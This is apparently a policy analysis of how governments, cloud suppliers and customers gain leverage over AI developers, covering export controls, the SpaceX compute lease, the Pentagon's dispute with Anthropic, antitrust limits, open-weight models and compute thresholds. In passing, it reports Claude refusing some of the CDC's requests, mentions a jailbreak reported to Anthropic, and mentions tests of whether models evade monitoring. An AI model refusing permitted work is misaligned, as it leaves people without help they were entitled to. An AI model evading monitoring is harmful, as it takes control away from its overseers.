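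Chatham House objects that stopping a model just before release does not slow development of the next one. Barring foreigners also cut off allied cyber defenders and safety institutes, which could have helped find the model's faults. For example, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

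OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Instead, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had requested this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

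Commerce had imposed no export controls on OpenAI. The company had been discussing its plans with the government and might have agreed to the request without Anthropic's example. But it had just seen its main competitor lose two models, and Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June executive order as an involuntary licensing system in practice.

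The White House says on August 1 it finished the "voluntary framework" for reviewing models, but it has not published it. Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

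The framework excludes open models, as the Diffusion Rule did, so companies may again be able to avoid it by publishing the weights. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the test more relevant to what the public will use, but evaluators then see the model at the stage Apollo Research considers too late.

Taking part could also bring risks for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that officials might ask more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that government systems holding those details could attract attackers.

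Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four government departments and offices on September 1 to obtain the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Until the administration releases that information, a developer that hasn't been briefed can't tell whether its next model needs a review, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors alike.

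### Whether Anthropic has kept its promises

Anthropic has kept the promises that outsiders can see. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, and by July 3 the company had published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
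- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others could find the technique.

Judging by Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to draft the scale, but a published draft is still far from a standard that governments accept.

Anthropic and the US government also jointly review applications for the highest level of Anthropic's vetted cyber programme, which is consistent with the company's promise to cooperate on releases. Neither side appears to have published whether government evaluators got later models early, how many jailbreaks Anthropic reported, or how much computing power it provided. Commerce has not publicly accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. As with NIH's short list of violations, this is weak evidence of compliance because nobody knows what went unreported.

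### Why the threat worked

In terms of the theoretical model described earlier, Anthropic had a poor outside option. It could keep selling its older models, but no other authority could let it sell the new ones, and a lawsuit might have taken months while competitors released theirs. Commerce could check directly whether Anthropic had met its main technical demand by trying the jailbreak on the new classifier. Its threat was credible because it had already carried it out. But Commerce also had reason to settle, since Rozenshtein observes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. This may be why it accepted promises as loose as the one about industry standards.

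The classifier is the best evidence that the order changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company considered the jailbreak minor, yet it blocked it within three weeks and accepted more false alarms as a result. The gain in safety may have been small if weaker models could do the same work. Early access is much weaker evidence. Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and had let it test Fable 5, so it might well have continued without any threat.

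Lutnick can reimpose controls whenever "circumstances change", which may even weaken the incentive to keep the promises. In the earlier model, a developer gains less from complying if the gatekeeper might punish it anyway. Anthropic had particular reason to expect such punishment, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another government sanction. That dispute also makes it hard to generalise from the case, because a company on better terms with the administration might have received a warning and more time, or resisted for longer.

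The order worked so quickly because Anthropic could switch the models off within hours, which would have been impossible if it had published their weights.

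## The gatekeeper's own interests and power

On May 6, 2026, five weeks before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. Anthropic had begun to rely on a private gatekeeper with interests of its own. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had absorbed his AI lab, xAI, which develops Grok, a competitor to Claude.

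Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Claude did things that "harm humanity". Read literally, this condition covers all of Claude's conduct, including on Amazon's or Google's chips. But Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that the clause was not in the press release and that it is unclear whether the contract contains it. Musk's posts gave no criteria for what counts as harm. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

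Musk screened Anthropic in a loose sense. He said he had spent time with its senior staff the week before and was impressed by what they did to keep Claude "good for humanity". He had called the company "evil" in February, and commercial motives probably explain more of the change than the screening does. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* points out that SpaceX had more chips than Grok's users needed, wanted income before going public, and could help the main rival of OpenAI, which Musk was suing. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that engineers had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres.

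### Where the lease stands

The lease has grown since May. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that each company gave to investors.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrives, expected in December |
| Total | About $44 to $46 billion, through May 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
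| Either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

From January, then, SpaceX can begin to end the lease without giving any reason, so it doesn't need a clause about humanity to threaten Anthropic. In late May, Musk gave a more ordinary reason why SpaceX might want the chips back, writing that it had asked for the short term itself and might need the compute if supply became "super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

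The ninety-day notice period also makes termination a poor response to an emergency. If Claude did something dangerous, Anthropic could keep using the chips for three months, long enough to finish a training run and copy out the weights. Before January, SpaceX could act on Musk's condition only if the contract contains a similar one or Anthropic broke another term.

Whether SpaceX would act depends on what it would lose. In June it told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was so scarce. If that is right, evicting Anthropic would cost little. But in the third quarter one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was making more than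 half its money from renting compute to those two companies. At the new rate, every month the chips stood empty would cost it about $3.1 billion. A shortage of compute makes a threat to evict a customer over safety more credible, but it makes evicting a competitor for other reasons just as cheap.

### Investors, suppliers and competitors

SpaceX's position is simpler than that of the large cloud firms, which often own stakes in their customers. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. They also rent computing power to it and develop models that compete with Claude. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

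Conflicts of interest add two terms to the cloud firm's choice between cutting off a customer and tolerating a breach. Let R be the lost rent, S the fall in the value of the firm's own shares in the customer, G the firm's gain when a competitor loses its chips, and L the expected cost of tolerating the breach. The firm cuts the customer off if

L + G > R + S.

With R = 30 and L = 10, the figures used earlier, the firm already prefers to do nothing. If it also owns shares that would lose 20 if it cut the customer off, it will act only if tolerating the breach would cost it more than 50. If it owns no shares and would gain 40 from a competitor's trouble, it has a reason to cut the customer off even without a breach, since 40 exceeds 30. The danger of the customer's model affects this decision only through L, which depends on whether anyone would hold the cloud firm responsible.

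A cloud provider's investment in an AI developer can be worth more to it than the developer's payments for compute. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in April Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, or about $10 billion a year, in an agreement that also brought further investment from Amazon. In the second quarter, Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. This gain is on paper, but Amazon could lose much of it by cutting off Anthropic's access to chips.

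Mixed motives also make a gatekeeper's safety warnings harder to interpret. Amazon researchers reported the jailbreak that preceded the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which competes with Amazon's own models. There is no evidence that Amazon meant to hurt Anthropic, and its shares in the company gave it a good reason not to. But if a supplier had no such stake, an outsider would find it difficult to tell a sincere warning from one made for competitive advantage.

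Large customers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the SpaceX agreements make up at most about 15%. SpaceX's share of the chips available next year is probably higher, since some of the other commitments run for longer. A start-up that rents from one firm has no such protection, and the firm would lose little revenue by cutting it off. Without outside pressure, suppliers will therefore tend to enforce their terms against small customers first.

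A big enough customer can impose conditions on its supplier. A supplier's securities filing, *Risk Factors*, discloses that its agreement with OpenAI restricts it from selling some products and services to certain named competitors. Contracts can evidently control who else gets compute, though this one protects a customer's market position rather than safety.

### A recipient stronger than the gatekeeper

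Anthropic was the gatekeeper in its dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

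Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing its conditions. It can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon also had good alternatives to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

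The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the armed forces decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. In an official memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander would have good reason to object. There was also a small precedent for unwanted refusals in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

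Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a human, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. It objected to a punishment that affected its business with everyone else, and argued that the government was retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

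Two courts have since reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, had denied the company a hearing beforehand and had exceeded the procurement law it relied on. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The government had also acted inconsistently. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here", referring to a draft contract.

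On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims. The two courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The dissenting judge, Karen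 LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant deceptive, hostile acts and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

The California ruling remained in effect after the Washington decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The case was still open in November.

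The Pentagon's refusal to buy Claude was an ordinary use of its freedom to buy elsewhere. Its designation of Anthropic went further and made it costly for a supplier to have set the condition at all. If the Washington ruling stands, an AI company that openly limits military uses of its model could be excluded from defence work on the ground that it might enforce those limits. A company with large government contracts may decide not to ask for limits. Anthropic kept its two limits, which it told the court could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more in cancelled contracts. But the limits seem to have changed which supplier the Pentagon used more than what the Pentagon was free to do. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed in an internal memo as "safety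 theater".

### When suppliers agree on terms

Anthropic would have had more leverage if every leading AI company had insisted on the same two limits. Cloud firms would also have more leverage over developers if they all set the same terms, because developers would have worse alternatives. But US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to refuse certain customers is a classic example.

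A good motive doesn't necessarily make such an agreement lawful. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though they wanted to stop what they considered piracy. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work, but the court held that the law doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Cloud firms that agreed to withhold chips from untested developers could face a similar ruling.

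Shared safety standards are easier to defend than a shared refusal. Industries often write them, and courts usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. But the way a standard is set matters a great deal. In a 1988 case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code. The Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability, and contrasted their conduct with standard-setting that relies on objective expert judgement and guards against members' commercial bias.

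AI companies now face this problem themselves. CBS News reports that a 2026 lawsuit accused the leading companies of violating antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate efforts to slow down. The suit is against developers, not their suppliers, but a ruling against them would probably also discourage cloud firms from coordinating. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as saying that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If companies will slow down only together and can't lawfully agree to do so, the decision falls to governments.

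There are several ways round the problem:

- Each supplier can decide independently to require the same published certificate. The law punishes agreements, and similar behaviour alone doesn't prove one.
- Suppliers can jointly ask a legislature to make the terms compulsory, since US law generally protects lobbying.
- Congress can create an exemption. The Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved.

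The first of these is the quickest, but it is unstable. A supplier that drops the requirement can win customers from those that keep it, and the others can't lawfully agree to stop it.

### Who gets shut out

If every supplier adopted the same requirement, it would bind developers more firmly, but an honest developer that failed the test would have no other supplier to turn to. The main objection to stronger gatekeeping is that it gives a few companies and governments the power to decide who may develop AI. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Fortune that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now".

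Safety checks would cost small developers more relative to their spending, because a check costs much the same whatever the customer's size. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's work. At $10,000 a week, a similar one would cost $280,000, or about 0.3% of the $86 million that the start-up in the earlier example pays for 20,000 chips. A university spin-off that rented 200 chips for the same 90 days would pay about $864,000, and the assessment would add almost a third to that. Large developers might even welcome such a rule, since it would burden their smaller competitors more.

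Developers in poorer countries may be refused access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, most countries would have received about 50,000 H100s each over three years through ordinary licences, roughly 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Under the November 2026 export rule, a Brazilian operator with a clean record can't import advanced chips without a licence, because officials fear that others in Brazil would divert chips.

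The objection has limits. Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and a small laboratory in Nairobi is more likely to lack the money for 20,000 chips than permission to buy them. Suppliers also have wide power to refuse customers without any safety rule. Under the present 90-day clause, SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease without a reason. It would have less power over Anthropic if the contract let it do so only for specified breaches. Safety conditions are most dangerous when they are vague, because a gatekeeper can then present a commercial or political decision as a safety decision.

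### Safeguards that exist and those that don't

Four safeguards would answer much of this objection. Each exists somewhere, though seldom where the stakes for frontier developers are highest.

| Safeguard | Where it exists | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The ONS data enclave, the November 2026 chip rule, Anthropic's cyber programme | Musk's condition, the White House's model reviews |
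| Notice and a chance to respond before exclusion | Ordinary debarment of US government contractors | The Pentagon's designation, the June export controls |
| A decision-maker without a commercial stake | EU regulators who approve researchers' access to platform data | Rented compute and model APIs |
| Thresholds that spare small users | The 12,000,000 TPP limit for data centres serving Chinese companies, the EU AI Act's 10^25 operations | NIH's exclusion of institutions in six countries |

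Thresholds are the easiest to add. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 operations. A check that applied only from that point would exempt nearly all small developers, but it would not help developers excluded because of their nationality.

*Independent administration* would deal with the cloud firms' conflicts of interest by having an outside body decide whether a developer had met the terms. The supplier would only carry out the decision. This would also look less like a boycott to an antitrust court. But a public body can be hostile to particular developers, as Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests, so developers would still need to be able to challenge decisions in court.

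An *appeal* takes time, and there may be little time if a model is already causing harm. One solution is to let the gatekeeper suspend access at once and hold a hearing within days. The Pentagon's letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal a designation that had already taken effect. Lin thought this opportunity came too late, because the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before a hearing.

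Constitutional rights to a hearing bind governments but not private suppliers such as SpaceX, whose customers are protected only by their contracts and general commercial law. Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for arbitration in London. Anthropic and SpaceX could agree to a similar provision when their fixed terms end in early 2027. They could list the events that would let SpaceX reclaim the chips, name an arbitrator to decide whether one had occurred, and bar SpaceX from using the chips for Grok until the arbitrator rules.

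## Substitutes, and how fast the leverage fades

If SpaceX took back its chips next year, Anthropic would rely more on its other suppliers. A start-up that lost its access to Claude might download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further. In the earlier model, O, the value of the outside option, rises as such alternatives improve. A developer that accepts a condition today may therefore have little reason to keep to it in a year or two.

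### Open-weight models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model was Ergo, which Amazon had released two days before. It scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

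This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier releases don't show a steady trend, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin had extrapolated that the gap would reach zero on that date, but Raschka measured it at three months that day.

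Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. That length doubled about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74). When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours.

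Open models are further behind the frontier on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 led the open models. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and had deliberately held back its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

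The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. All these figures leave out the stronger models that closed labs use internally before release.

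A customer that wants to avoid safeguards may prefer an older model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concluded in June that limits on access to cyber-capable models no longer served a purpose. That conclusion is too strong if the lag behind the frontier is six months, because Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in two months. A vetting scheme can give defenders a head start, but it can't keep attackers from gaining the same ability for long.

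Commercial developers have more to lose by switching. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs might pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback. A coding tool that fell three months behind its rivals could lose many of its customers, so for such a company O is still well below V.

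### Other chips and other countries

An open model doesn't replace the chips needed to train a better one. Chinese developers have a domestic alternative in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which on paper has about four-fifths of an H100's computing speed. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

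Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. That would be about 480,000 H100-equivalents, under a third of OpenAI's capacity a year earlier. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, would fall from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and expanding production faster. These are forecasts, and China has a strong incentive to exceed them. But its chip makers need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies in South Korea and the United States and has been under US export controls since December 2024.

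Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models. In 2025 the company described using about 6,000 of them to train a model with 718 billion parameters. A few months later, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so US leverage will probably fade first over Chinese companies that only want to run models.

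An American developer that falls out with Nvidia can use AI chips designed by AMD, Google or Amazon instead. But TSMC makes the advanced versions of all of these, so a government with authority over TSMC could still restrict the developer's supply.

*Owning a cluster* ends a developer's dependence on the cloud firm. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the start-up's 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, not counting the building and electricity. That is about seven times the rent for its 90-day run. Construction usually takes a year or more, though Musk's xAI, which had enough money and an empty factory, installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. Threatening to cancel a lease will work on most developers for at least as long as it takes them to build a replacement, but the largest can start building before they need one.

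Developers can only partly escape American conditions by moving abroad. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from an incomplete list of large clusters, that about three-quarters of their computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The remaining tenth was spread across the rest of the world and ran mainly on American-designed chips. A developer that rents in Malaysia or the Gulf can avoid an American cloud firm's contract, but the data centre still has to satisfy the US Bureau of Industry and Security to get its next shipment of chips. Developers willing to break the law can also use smuggled chips.

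### Scarcity

A shortage gives suppliers more leverage because customers they refuse can't easily find chips elsewhere. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the leading buyers' budgets are growing faster than the supply.

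In the earlier example, access was worth V = 100, the outside option was worth O = 60 and compliance cost c = 20, so without a fine the cloud firm had to detect half of all breaches. If a shortage reduces O to 30, the start-up loses 70 when it loses access, and the cloud firm needs to detect only 29% of breaches.

But the supplier may prefer to use its advantage to charge more. V is the value of access minus its price, so if the supplier raises the price by 50, V falls to 50, and the start-up would lose only 20 if cut off. It would then comply only if the supplier detected every breach. A supplier that charges as much as customers will pay therefore has little left to threaten them with, and it would have to weigh a safety condition against the higher price.

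Shortages also encourage customers to protect themselves by signing long contracts, spreading their orders across suppliers and building their own data centres, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. When that capacity arrives, these customers will depend less on each supplier than they did before the shortage. During the shortage, suppliers can most easily impose conditions on newcomers that haven't reserved chips.

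### Better algorithms

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models and tests on a single scale in order to measure this, and estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6^t.

The table starts from 10^26 operations and assumes, as before, that each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The last column uses 760 H100s, about the most that an overseas data centre can rent to Chinese companies before its chip supplier needs a licence under the November 2026 rule.

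| When | Operations needed | Rent | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | $139 million | Over 10 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | 21 months |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million | 15 weeks |

A data centre that is far too small to matter today could thus reproduce the same capability in 2028 without breaking any rule.

It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls several times a year, and perhaps ten times or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year. A tenfold fall takes ln 10 ÷ ln a years, where a is the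 yearly improvement factor. That is over four years at 1.7-fold, 15 months at sixfold and seven months at sixtyfold.

These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's higher figure includes training after the initial stage and tracks the models that reached each level with the least compute. These models can use methods, and sometimes answers, that others paid to develop, so the figure may describe followers better than leaders. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many past improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, a developer with very few chips gains less than the average improvement.

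### What happens to fixed thresholds

California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded that threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer.

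The law may still cover Anthropic, because the definition quoted by National Law Review counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training even one model above the limit. But duties that attach to each frontier model could still miss most of Anthropic's releases, and a cloud contract that required safety tests only above 10^26 operations would miss them too. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that companies would deliberately stay just below the threshold. Better algorithms let them do so without giving up much capability, and some may stay below it without trying.

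backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, called Plan A, would require developers to publish better algorithms, on the reasoning that this is safe if inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to make use of them. If frontier models need less compute than its designers thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner.

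Vladimir Nesov replied there that training the most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations, since Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models. Nesov guesses that the first Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. If new methods have made training three times as efficient since then, a copy would still need about 10^26. These are an outsider's estimates, but they show that a threshold can exclude most of a company's models and still cover the most dangerous one.

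Regulators could lower the threshold to keep pace, and California must review its definitions every year. To match a sixfold improvement each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 within two years. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in about 80 days, so a check meant for a handful of frontier developers would begin to cover universities and small companies.

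The alternative is to set the limit by what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this measure misses much of the recent progress. According to the summary in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores on a capability index rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. Kaplan would instead combine such an index with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

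That would track the danger more closely than a count of operations does. But a cloud firm can estimate operations from its billing records, while it would need the developer's cooperation or an outside evaluator to assess anything on Kaplan's list. As algorithms improve, the one quantity a compute supplier can check by itself becomes a worse guide to what its customers are building.

### Leaders and followers

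A common reply is that the same efficiency gains let the leaders build better models, so whoever wants to be at the frontier still needs the most compute. Anthropic's spending supports this, since it quadrupled each year while algorithms were improving rapidly.

A rough calculation shows how much the distance from the frontier matters. Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor g each year and efficiency improves by a factor a. A developer that is content to stay L years behind needs to match what the leader trained L years ago, at today's lower cost. As a share of the leader's current training compute, that is

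(g × a)^(−L).

If a = 6 and training runs grew as fast as Anthropic's spending (g = 4), a developer needs 45% of the leader's compute to stay three months behind, 20% to stay six months behind and 4% to stay a year behind. Training runs may have grown more slowly than spending, because much of the spending goes on serving customers. With no growth, the shares would be 64%, 41% and 17%. In either case, a follower that can distil the leader's answers would need less.

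Compute suppliers can expect to keep their leverage over leading developers for as long as those developers want to stay in the lead. Leaders also need chips every day to run experiments and serve customers, so losing access to them would hurt even between training runs. This favours placing conditions on the leaders, whose models reach dangerous capabilities first. It is a weaker argument for compute controls in general, because a capability remains dangerous after the leaders have moved past it. A year later, a developer with a twentieth of the chips may have the same capability, and no supplier would have noticed anything unusual.

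### When other data will do

A developer can replace gated data if it can get the missing information elsewhere. Synthetic data, which a model or program generates, works well where a computer can check the result. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to prove geometry theorems from 100 million synthetic examples, without any human proofs. A developer can do something similar for programming by generating many solutions and keeping those that pass the tests. A website that withholds its collection of solved exercises has little leverage over such a developer.

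Checking matters because a generator can't invent facts about the world. Let X be the facts a developer wants to learn, D the data its generator learned from and S the synthetic data. If S depends on X only through D, information theory guarantees that

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that has never seen patients with a rare disease can produce a million plausible records of them, and the records will reveal nothing about the disease beyond what was already in D. A proof checker or a laboratory experiment gets round the limit by adding information from outside.

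Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when models are trained on the output of earlier models over several generations, they gradually forget rare cases. Later work found that keeping the original data in the training mix largely prevents this, but doing so requires access to that data.

For general text, public collections are a partial substitute. In 2025 researchers assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train models with seven billion parameters. These performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta trained with similar compute but without limiting itself to such text. Nobody has shown that a collection like this would be enough for a frontier model. It also can't supply today's news, so publishers keep some leverage over companies that want current material.

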